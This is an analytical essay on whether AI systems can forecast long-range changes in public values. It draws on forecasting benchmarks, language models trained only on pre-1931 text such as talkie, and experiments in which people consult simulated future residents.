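Outside the study of values, AI forecasting has improved very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in performance between several systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

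The forecasting platform Metaculus found similar progress in a tournament from January to April 2026. On 99 questions, a team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, a difference well within the margin of error. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had trailed by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

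Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares current AI with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they do better in teams. It also suspects that some systems copy prediction-market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined this on the benchmark's market questions in August. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 scored worse than the market price they had received, and none reliably beat it after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median came close but did not reliably beat it either.

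The Institute acknowledges that its 2024 baseline becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Even on a sceptical reading, though, today's best systems are far better forecasters than GPT-4o was. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes much of this improvement to thoroughness. It says an AI can base nearly every part of a forecast on records of how often similar things have happened, and can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. It nevertheless compares the tournament results to exhibition matches.

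### From months to decades

The tournament questions cover events such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March. All the questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved by May. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder to give extra weight to the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time." This is sensible advice for forecasts over a few months. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose by about one point a year between 1973 and 2021, less than the survey's margin of error, so a no-change forecast over four months would have been almost impossible to beat.

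Over fifty years the same advice would have failed badly, but extrapolating the trend would be unreliable too. If acceptance rose one point a year from 62% in 2021, it would pass 100% before 2060. A forecaster for 2075 has to judge where the rise will level off or whether it will reverse, and a record of accurate forecasts about car deliveries is little evidence that they can do this.

Ghenis argues that long-range forecasts of values may be more reliable than short-range ones, because younger generations keep replacing older ones through temporary setbacks. The age gap in attitudes to same-sex relations supports this argument. In 2024, people under 30 were still 24 points more accepting than people over 65, so acceptance would rise again if everyone kept their opinion for life. Random fluctuations also tend to cancel out over decades, while a steady trend adds up. But an error about the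 trend adds up too. If a model predicts a rise of one point a year and opinion instead falls by half a point a year, the forecast will be off by 4.5 points after three years and by 75 after fifty.

Tournament forecasters also have two advantages over a forecaster of distant values. They can read news about events already under way, as Preseen's agent did when it followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. Their developers can also rerun a bot on thousands of resolved questions and learn from its mistakes. A forecaster of values fifty years ahead has no such news to read, and a developer who changes the method today won't learn until 2076 whether the change helped.

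Many decisions also require a conditional forecast, such as what residents will want if a town removes its cars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test. The same article says that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI every year, perhaps because they start from historical rates and adjust only slightly. GPT-3.5's small movements from the 2010 survey look similar, and good forecasters could underestimate rapid moral change in the same way.

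AI forecasters readily answer long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that American respiratory infections will be halved by 2040. It gave detailed, plausible reasons, but nobody can score the forecast for fourteen years. The one study of 25-year forecasts that Astral Codex Ten mentions tested people. To run a comparable test on AI without waiting a generation, researchers would need a model that knows nothing of recent decades.

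## Models trained only on old text as a test of foresight

A historically bounded model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. If that date is the end of 1930, 1975 is roughly as far in the model's future as 2071 is for a model from 2026, but anyone can look up what people thought in 1975. According to highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian news report, David Duvenaud, who helped build the best-known model of this type, says one reason for the work is to test long-range forecasting methods by comparing the model's predictions with recorded history.

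Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 does not have the same effect as training it only on earlier text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, argue that no prompt can fully remove a model's hindsight. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot stop knowing about the war and the Holocaust that followed. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, cite evidence that such instructions are especially unreliable when the later knowledge affects the answer only indirectly. A modern model might avoid mentioning the war and still describe the Germany of 1930 as a country heading for disaster. Some developers therefore train models from scratch on old text alone.

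### Talkie and similar models

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest such model its developers know of, released in April. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The developers chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published before then.

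All of this text first appeared on paper, so software had to transcribe it from scanned pages, and the errors made training less effective. In the developers' experiments, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

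Levine and colleagues also trained a twin model with the same architecture on modern web text. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests of knowledge, though removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closes about half of the gap.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. On September 16, their page still said that they hoped to release it "this summer", and no report of its release had appeared by early October. They estimate that they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

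Two other projects use earlier or more varied cutoff dates. Ranke-4B, by Göttlich and colleagues in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of that text came from books in Harvard's library.

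### Talkie on the year 2026

When someone asked talkie about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, with iron railways across the continent and steamships connecting London and New York in ten days. People would spend the winter in Paris and the summer in London. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports this answer and another, which predicted that there would be no second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away."

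The steamships are the oddest detail in Talkie's forecast for 2026, because the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The forecast was out of date before the model's training text ended. The model probably reproduced some nineteenth-century writer's idea of the future. Ma and colleagues found a similar lag in modern models, which gave simulated Americans the musical tastes of earlier decades.

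Talkie's answer about war was better than it first sounds, because it also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. But newspapers had discussed both rivalries before 1931, and talkie's training data accidentally included some text about the Second World War. Asking the same question again might also have produced a different answer. These replies are anecdotes and provide little evidence of how well the model forecasts.

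### How surprising later events are

Levine and colleagues also made a systematic measurement. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from "On This Day", a New York Times feature, and calculated how improbable each description was according to talkie. Researchers call a text surprising to a model when the model assigns it a low probability. The usual unit is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes).

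One character of English takes about one byte. If a model gives a 60-character description a probability of one in 2⁶⁰, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. At one in 2⁹⁰, it is 1.5 bits per byte. Dividing by length keeps long descriptions from counting as more surprising just because they are long.

On average, events after 1930 were more surprising to talkie than earlier ones. Surprise rose most for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it was nearly flat and fell slightly for recent events, so the rise in the historical models is not simply due to modern events being harder to describe in predictable words.

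These curves are good evidence that the training text mostly ends where the developers intended. They are weaker evidence about foresight, because they depend on how an event is described as well as on the event itself. A report of the first satellite contains the word "Sputnik", which English speakers hardly used before 1957, so the report would score as surprising even if Talkie gave space travel a high probability. A report that a president signed a trade agreement would score as less surprising, though nobody in 1930 could have foreseen that particular agreement.

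The levelling off is also ambiguous. It could mean that talkie predicts the 2000s no worse than the 1960s, or that the text of 1930 was already no help in predicting the 1960s, so talkie's predictions for later decades couldn't get any worse.

A model's surprise at events is even weaker evidence about values. In 1967, the Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage, though most Americans polled still disapproved of such marriages. A model could have correctly rated the ruling as likely and still been badly wrong about public opinion.

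A test of foresight about values could compare the probabilities a model gives to sentences that differ only in their verdict. After the heading "from an American magazine of 1965", for example, the test could compare "most people now approve of wives going out to work" with the same sentence using "disapprove". *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar experiment for studying the past. A researcher would take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how its probability changes with the stated date, country or type of publication. According to the paper, none of the models tested is good enough yet to provide a firm foundation for this experiment.

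### How well models represent the past

Underwood and colleagues published Chronologic in September 2026 to test whether models can write as people did at a given time and place. Its 866 questions concern English-language settings between 1831 and 1930. The answers come from 187 texts of the time, including diaries, trial records, textbooks, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in Bombay and Tokyo.

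Some questions ask for facts or for a missing phrase. Harder ones ask for a passage that could have appeared in a particular source. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model has to answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. Basu gave the main credit to Indians, whereas an official report under British rule in 1882 had given it to Macaulay. The answer therefore has to match the person's opinions as well as the prose style of the period.

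The table shows scores out of 100 for models' free-form answers. Claude models judged the answers, so Underwood and colleagues left out models by Anthropic, Claude's developer. A separate program estimated the date of the prose, and the last column shows how many years too late its estimates were on average.

| Model | Missing text | Written passages | Knowledge and inference | Dating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
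| Talkie (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

The newest general models easily beat talkie, even though their training text includes material from after 1930. They still have trouble with written passages, where authentic answers score an average of 90. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model's portrayal of the past is fully persuasive yet. The typical fault is caricature, such as nineteenth-century dialogue in which characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people would not, or women who are too pious.

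The models caricature nineteenth-century women even though such women left a great deal of writing that could correct the stereotype, which is a bad sign for simulated people from 2075. Underwood and colleagues also found that models with extended reasoning could tell their own poor answers from authentic ones with 71 to 84% accuracy. This method cannot improve a panel from 2075, because there are no authentic answers to compare with the simulated ones.

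The models did, however, use the stated time and place. When GPT-5.4 received the right questions with the wrong descriptions of their settings, its score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

Talkie did better in a second form of the test, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to an authentic answer and several false ones. Before post-training, it rated the authentic answer most probable in 39.5% of the questions about missing text, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. For written passages, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. Talkie still rated a false answer highest more often than not. Underwood and colleagues regard assigning these probabilities as a different ability from writing one suitable answer. It may be the more useful ability for forecasting values, because public opinion is a range of views, and one convincing speaker reveals little about how common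 each view is.

### Later text and missing people

Any apparent foresight in a historical model could come from later text that leaked into its training data. A smaller, earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The released version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues filtered the training text for anachronisms, but wrong dates in catalogues and later introductions to old books can still let modern material through.

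Luo and colleagues traced one way that later text leaks into the training data. Library records may date a periodical by the year it began, so volumes from the 1960s can be mistaken for text from before 1913. This misdating explains TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They also asked the historical models about individual events. By the looser of two standards, talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of the 1,025 events after its cutoff. That low rate is some reassurance, but talkie showed knowledge of only 53.3% of the events before its cutoff, so it may have learned from other leaked text that it couldn't recall when asked.

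Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked attitudes are harder to find than leaked facts. A few essays from the 1960s could teach a model which opinions about race were becoming more common. If the essays named no recent person or event, a filter might miss them, and the model would later seem to have predicted the change.

Post-training can also bring in modern attitudes. To avoid teaching talkie the habits of a modern assistant, Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well talkie followed instructions, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to smooth its manner. They accept that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and report that the smaller version wrote in bulleted lists afterwards. If the judge also preferred more tolerant answers, talkie could appear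 to anticipate later values that it had learned from a 2026 model. TypewriterLM's developers took stricter precautions. They built its example answers from old documents and allowed only words found in the source passage, plus a short list of common function words, but Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

Talkie is also a weak model by current standards. According to highload.tech, it identified the Nazis as an antisemitic party but said their leader was Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870. Adolf Hitler was born in 1889, and his party had become the second largest in the German parliament before talkie's cutoff. If talkie forecasts badly, the cause may be the model's weakness rather than the limits of old text.

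Finally, the written record leaves most people out. Those who could write, publish and have their work preserved were richer and better connected than the rest. Göttlich and colleagues report that a researcher named Ahmad warned at their workshop that the survival of archives and decisions about what to digitise favour some countries and languages and can reproduce colonial hierarchies. An opinion poll from 1950, by contrast, includes farm workers and factory hands who never published anything. Talkie's forecasts could therefore start from the wrong picture of public opinion in 1930.

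### Conversations with a model from 1930

In 2024, Varnum, Baumard, Atari and Gray proposed using historical models in place of research participants who are no longer alive. Underwood and colleagues quote the Varnum group's hope of reproducing the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the training text. Göttlich and colleagues hope to measure attitudes in periods before anyone conducted surveys. Both proposals assume that a model of old texts also models the people alive when those texts were written.

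Yakura and colleagues avoided that assumption by studying living people. In their Time Machine Experiment, 240 adults from the United States and Britain talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. The experiment was about the illusion of moral decline, the common belief that people used to be more moral than they are now. Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago.

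The main task was to predict how the model would judge four situations and what reason it would give. The researchers drew these at random from a set of 12:

- married women's paid work
- contraception
- the death penalty
- physical punishment of children
- euthanasia
- abortion
- interracial marriage
- sex before marriage
- same-sex relations
- women in high political office
- police permits for buying guns
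- employing an openly homosexual teacher

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the 12. In the group that talked to talkie, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed. The perceived moral decline shrank by 0.87 points in this group and by 0.08 in the other. The difference of 0.79 points is 0.56 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. On a second measure, how well people lived up to their own values, the effect was 0.39 standard deviations.

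Participants who had talked to talkie also said more often that the session gave them new insight (an effect of 0.41), but there was little sign that it made them reconsider their own values. One wrote that it made them wonder which present beliefs "future generations will find shocking".

Yakura and colleagues warn that talkie does not show what people in 1930 believed. Yet participants lowered their opinion of those people after a session that typically lasted 22 minutes. That may have been reasonable, since talkie learned from texts of the period. But participants also lowered their ratings of people from 20 years ago by more than the other group did, although talkie has almost no information about 2006. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants may have adjusted that rating to fit their new view of the more distant past.

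The experiment therefore offers some indirect support for the charge that people would mistake a simulated future person for a source of foresight. But the participants knew that talkie was a historical model, and the two models differed in ability and style as well as in their dates. The past was also likely to look bad on the 12 topics, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

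### A test against old opinion polls

Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's verdicts with old polls. Eight of the 12 items came from questions that Gallup first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969. Talkie's usual verdict matched the direction of public opinion on five of the eight, and coin flips would match at least five 36% of the time. Because no polls on these topics exist from 1930 or earlier, Yakura and colleagues treat the result as evidence about the model's voice rather than as a test.

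It also wasn't a test of foresight, because nobody had told talkie to speak for a later decade. A proper test would have a historical model answer as a citizen of, say, 1970 and score its answers against polls from that year. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would resemble Ghenis's forecasts of the General Social Survey, but the model would be much less likely to have seen the results.

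The natural baseline is a no-change forecast, but for talkie this is hard to obtain, because Gallup's polls began only in 1935. A researcher could use talkie's own answers as a citizen of 1930 instead. It might be better to use a version of Ranke-4B that ends in 1946, since about a decade of polls came before that date. The score could then be

skill = 1 − (model's mean absolute error) / (mean absolute error of no change).

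A positive score means that the model beat the no-change forecast. Suppose three questions gave these results (all invented, in percent):

| Question | Poll in 1945 | Model's forecast for 1970 | Poll in 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of wives taking paid work | 20 | 30 | 55 |
| Support stricter gun laws | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| Oppose the death penalty | 35 | 45 | 30 |

The no-change forecast misses by 35, 2 and 5 points, a mean of 14. The model misses by 25, 8 and 15 points, a mean of 16, so its skill is −0.14. It added ten points to every figure, which helped on the first question and hurt on the other two. If the researcher had asked only the first question, about wives' paid work, the model's skill would have been 0.29, and it would have appeared able to forecast.

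The choice of questions can bias the test, because researchers today know which attitudes changed and tend to think of famous changes first. To avoid this, they could choose a rule before looking at the later results, such as using every suitable question that Gallup asked before the cutoff and repeated at least twenty years afterwards. Suitable questions are scarce. Yakura and colleagues started with more than 400 candidates and kept only 41, partly because many old questions were about facts, habits or predictions.

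It would also help to ask for percentages as well as role-played answers, because role-played answers varied much less than those of living respondents in the comparisons. The researcher should assess predicted changes separately from predicted levels. If talkie put approval of working wives at 40% in 1930 and 60% in 1970, its prediction of a 20-point rise could be accurate even if both figures were too high, as they might be if it had learned mainly from educated writers.

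Talkie's modern twin could be a control, because it has the same architecture but was trained on text written after 1970. If the twin also failed to reproduce the 1970 poll results, talkie's failure would be weak evidence about foresight, since the model's small size and an awkward prompt would be more likely causes. If the twin did well and talkie did no better than the no-change forecast, the most likely explanation would be the decades of text missing from talkie's training.

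A single cutoff would still test foresight over only one stretch of history. Yakura and colleagues propose a series of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, to separate the effect of the cutoff date from that of a model's other properties. The same series could show whether a model that foresaw the changes of one period also foresaw those of the next.

If a 1930 model failed, models from 2026 might still succeed, because they are trained on far more text, including ninety years of opinion polls that show how attitudes have moved. Success would be more informative, provided that it could not be explained by later text leaking into the training data. But it would apply only to some values, because a fair test can use only questions that are intelligible from the model's training text. Even then, passing would show only that the model could predict which opinions already in print would spread.

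## Consultations with simulated future people so far

Several public bodies and researchers have consulted simulated future people, or proposed to, without proof that models can foresee changes in values. The idea has a precedent in Japan, where residents and officials hold meetings in which they speak as members of an imaginary future generation. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo first promoted this method, known as Future Design, in 2012, according to the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature (2025).

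### Fifteen water officials in 2050

Saijo (2025) explains in *Future Design* that participants keep their present age and experience but imagine they have arrived in 2050, then describe how society got there. He says they compromise more readily this way than when they discuss the same futures as themselves. Some meetings have had practical results. In the town of Yahaba, residents proposed raising their own water charges, and the Future Design Research Center reports that the increase went ahead.

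Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, studied the method in Suita, a city of about 370,000 people in Osaka Prefecture. Like many Japanese cities, it has to replace old pipes while its income from water charges falls. Fifteen employees of the city's water bureau, in three groups of five, met five times in August and September 2022, for about two and a half hours each time.

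In the first session, participants spoke as themselves, describing Suita and its water supply in 2050 and proposing measures for the bureau's plan for 2030 onwards. In the second, they assessed decisions their predecessors had faced about thirty years earlier and wrote advice to those predecessors. One decision concerned a reservoir planned because demand was expected to grow. The bureau never built it, partly because demand was low.

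From the third session on, the staff played residents of 2050. They used the present tense for that year and the past tense for everything before it, and again answered the questions from the first session. When anyone started predicting what that year would be like, a facilitator reminded them that they already lived in 2050.

Participants' answers changed when they took the role of residents of 2050. One group had first expected robots, drones and much shorter working hours. In the new role, its members added underground shelters and homes that recycle their own water, because they imagined that wars and disasters had struck by then. In two groups, "population decline" was among the most prominent terms at first, and "CO2" or "food loss" was among them later. Hara and colleagues report that the proposed measures also changed, mainly because participants judged them by different criteria.

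However, all fifteen people went through the sessions in the same order, so the extra hours of discussion or the study of old decisions could also explain the change. The contrast is also less sharp than Hara and colleagues suggest. They write that no specific environmental problem was prominent while the staff spoke as themselves, but their list for those discussions includes "extreme weather" and "45°C". A controlled laboratory experiment they cite, by Kamijo and colleagues, provides better evidence. In that experiment, imaginary future generations made groups more likely to favour later generations, even at a cost to the groups themselves.

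The people playing residents of 2050 also drew on ideas from 2022. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals had been prominent in all three groups' first discussions, and one group then invented a sequel called "SDGs+". The criticism that a simulation reflects the present therefore applies to human role-players too.

### When a machine plays the part

Human role-players imagine the future themselves, and they are also the people who need to think about it. The Suita staff had to work out what life in a city would be like after a disaster, and the experiment measured how this changed their own proposals. If a model plays the resident of 2050, the officials interview it instead. They may still learn from the conversation, but they don't have to imagine the future themselves.

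The Future Design Research Center acknowledges that becoming an imaginary future person is not easy. Japan's Ministry of Finance offers an introductory workshop for those who find it difficult. Participants use cards to picture a future town, chat as neighbours in the 2050s and then write messages to people in the 2020s. Saijo has found that young participants tend to mention flying cars and gadgets, while older ones more often describe how society is organised. He thinks older people are freer to consider what is best for society because they don't expect to be alive in 2050. The flying cars resemble the stock figures a model may fall back on when it has no real examples.

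Everyone at a Future Design meeting also knows that it is role-play. In Suita, for example, participants knew that the person speaking as a resident of 2050 was a colleague from the water bureau. In a 2019 talk on the philosophy of Future Design, Miyata accepts that real dialogue with future people is impossible and asks whether this has to be a defect. Miyata values the method because it changes how participants talk with one another and whom they include when they say "we". In Miyata's view, it should draw on what participants know and care about, and must not impose a predetermined answer. On this view, the participants need to do the talking themselves, even if the future residents they imagine are inaccurate.

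### Four young Europeans from 2040

The European Commission's Policy Lab has built four AI characters for visitors to talk to. Rowan, Nova, Cypher and Zane are young activists travelling to a European youth conference in 2040. According to the lab's *Coming of Age 20/40*, the team looked for early signs of change, held workshops with people aged 18 to 30, worked with design students for a semester and drew on speculative fiction. The designers developed the characters and their possessions together, then scripted and tuned a voice system to speak as each character.

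Much of this material consisted of present-day worries, such as housing costs, insecure platform work, mental health and extreme weather. The young adults in the workshops will be in their thirties and forties in 2040, and the people who will be 20 then were still small children when the workshops took place. The Lab does not present the four as a sample of young Europeans, and they would be a very odd one. Nova, for example, campaigns for the recognition of non-human consciousness and travels with a "cat sister" in a transparent backpack.

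At a workshop that the EU Policy Lab described in May 2026, participants examined four backpacks that citizens of the future had supposedly left behind. They then spoke to the owners through "Orbs", small devices with a microphone, a speaker and a screen. Suggested questions covered what the characters cared about and which policies could support them, but the conversations soon drifted to the meaning of life and spirituality.

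The staging was openly playful, and the session ended with a presentation on speculative methods. Participants still wanted reassurance that the futures were not arbitrary, and the Lab cites its search for early signs of change as the basis for those futures. This gives a little support to the criticism that people mistake such simulations for foresight. People who know a character is invented may still want to hear that it is well founded, and a list of real trends can make invented opinions seem better supported than they are.

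The Lab reports only impressions, with no questionnaire or other formal measurement. It says the objects prompted richer discussion than the AI characters did. Participants could interpret a "sensory limitation visor" in many ways, whereas the characters' answers sometimes seemed too specific and left less room for other views. Some exchanges began to feel like interrogations.

### Proposals to give AI a voice or a vote

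In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2024), Scheuermann and Aristidou want AI to take part in actual decisions. They distinguish a right to speak from a right to decide, which gives four roles. A facilitator has neither right but might reserve time on an agenda for the concerns of absent groups. A consultant gives advice. An optimiser makes decisions, such as how to divide a conservation budget, without joining the discussion. A collaborator speaks and votes.

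The article describes no finished persona and no test with participants. Scheuermann and Aristidou see complex ethical problems in the two roles with decision rights. They propose that stakeholders and experts decide which rights a system gets and that stakeholders contribute to its training, but future people can do neither.

They expect AI to go beyond its training data, and borrow a distinction from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, between interpolating, extrapolating and inventing. Their example of extrapolation is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from human games, then played against itself millions of times and found strategies absent from those games. But AlphaGo's new strategies could be tested because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and there is no such test for a model's extrapolation to the opinions of 2075.

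The model's role matters because a board can reject a consultant's advice if the reasons are poor, but it must count a collaborator's vote even if the collaborator persuades nobody. If the model only repeats today's opinion, giving it a vote counts that opinion twice.

United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence Models for Inclusive Participation in Policy Decision Making* (2025) concedes that "we will never know for sure" what future generations would tell us. It still calls AI proxies for them a strong example of how simulation could help with decisions, for instance on climate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI proxies could represent children, animals and future generations in lawmaking.

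A more modest use was in Higashikagura, a town in Hokkaido, where young residents, mainly of junior-high-school age, used ChatGPT while discussing a vision for 2050, when most of them will be around 40. Taniguchi and Takenaka (2025), in a report for the Japanese think tank NIRA, say the participants began with everyday complaints and moved on to policy ideas that combined ChatGPT's answers with their own thoughts. The young residents did much of the thinking themselves. Taniguchi and Takenaka list speaking for absent people, including future people, among the possible uses of AI in such meetings. They also warn of false or politically slanted output and recommend keeping people at the centre of the discussion.

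### Letters from 2050

Some researchers are more interested in how a simulated future person affects the people who talk to it. Maruyama's *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI* describes a project in which a model acts as a "virtual future generation", with the aim of making Future Design easier to run on a large scale. The system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), and it gives emotionally engaging replies. Software that identifies arguments then measures how participants' environmental ethics have shifted after the conversation.

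Maruyama's abstract reports no results and doesn't specify what participants will learn about the system. Scientific documents may improve what a persona says about rainfall in 2050, but they don't contain the values of people living then. The planned measurement can't show whether the persona represents those values correctly, because a persuasive persona with the wrong values could shift participants' views as much as one with the right values.

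*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They showed 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050 that drew on projections from a climate simulator. In one, the public had supported a package of climate policies, and in the other it had rejected them. One group read the scenarios as factual reports. A second read letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of an unnamed person living in 2050. The third read similar letters in the name of their own child, after entering the child's name, age, gender and location and choosing an avatar.

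The researchers introduced the study to the parents only as "Perspectives on Future Scenarios" and explained more at the end. Afterwards, parents rated the policies and could donate a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. The table shows how the two letter groups differed from the group that read the reports, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Letter from a future person | Letter from own future child |
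|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern for people in 2050 (points) | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Support for the policy package (1–7 scale) | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Donated the bonus (percentage points) | +3 (−2 to +9) | +4 (−2 to +10) |
| Perceived likelihood of the better future (1–7 scale) | −0.42 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.09) |

The letters made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, but the experiment detected no effect on policy support or donations. The intervals for policy support allow only small effects, while the wider intervals for donations allow an increase of several percentage points. Making the letter personal had no detectable additional effect. The letters also made the better future seem less likely, which may have offset some of the effect of greater empathy, though Powdthavee and colleagues are cautious about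 this explanation.

The letters may have raised empathy by less than the table suggests. As planned, the analysis included only parents who had opened both scenarios, which left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups started at about the same size, more parents skipped a letter than skipped a report, and those who read both letters may have been unusually interested in the subject.

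The opinions in the letters were also circular in an unusually direct way. In both versions of 2050, the writer approves of the policies that the parents were about to rate. In the better future, the writer calls the higher income tax "such a small price to pay", and in the worse one, the writer regrets that people resisted the policies. This approval was part of the experimental material and did not come from a forecast of values. People who grew up in the worse future might have adapted to it, like the motorists in the imaginary car town, and seen little to regret.

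Powdthavee and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wrote letters themselves. In one study, writing to one's future child increased donations to environmental causes. A study in 63 countries found that writing to future generations was among the most effective ways to raise support for climate policy. Composing a letter may make people think harder than reading one does. But these studies differed in more than who wrote the letter, so testing this explanation would require randomly assigning parents to write or read one.

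### What participants valued and feared

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people react to AI personas in a live debate, though its personas represent absent people who are already alive rather than future people. Fulay and Roy tested their tool in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. They had the idea after students at an earlier assembly struggled to play assigned characters convincingly. GPT-4o read a transcript of the discussion and invented three people whose views were missing, each with a job, an income, a political leaning and a life story. At least one had to have little interest in sustainability. The model received no interviews or surveys from the groups these personas were meant to represent.

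The students agreed most strongly that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and one liked having "blind spots on demand". The life stories made abstract concerns concrete. After reading about Tony, a small-business owner, a student said it wasn't that he didn't care about climate change but that he couldn't afford to. Two groups adapted questions about small businesses from the personas' suggestions and added them to their list for an expert panel. But the students left out most of the suggested questions, and some found them too general or redundant.

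One student feared the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points without inventing people to voice them. A facilitator thought presenting it as role-play would ease the discomfort of mixing realism with fiction. Fulay and Roy did not ask real shopkeepers or campus staff whether the personas represented them well. After the session, students reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but they had also taken part in other discussions that day.

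Organisers can't invite people who haven't been born, but many of the people concerned by a panel set in 2040 are children now, so the fear of a poor substitute still applies. A town that interviews a simulated 25-year-old from 2040 might feel less need to talk to its eleven-year-olds, who can at least answer for themselves, even though their opinions will change.

### No checks for accuracy

None of these projects reports checking whether its future people were accurate. The letters experiment included a question about whether the child's letter seemed realistic, but a letter can seem realistic and still be wrong. A full check has to wait until 2040 or 2050, though organisers could make one possible by keeping the prompts, model version and answers. Until then, they could test how well the same system represents people today. It may not do so well, since Jang and colleagues found that simulated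 citizens do not reliably reproduce present opinion.

None of the projects reports comparing its future person with the same persona without the future date. In the letters experiment, even the factual reports were set in 2050, so the study can't show whether the date had any effect. A letter from a present-day neighbour who had lost a home in a fire might have raised empathy just as much. The Policy Lab could run this comparison fairly easily by presenting Nova to half its visitors as a campaigner from 2026. If both halves came away with the same policy ideas, the future date would have had no effect on those ideas.

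### Provoking thought without predicting

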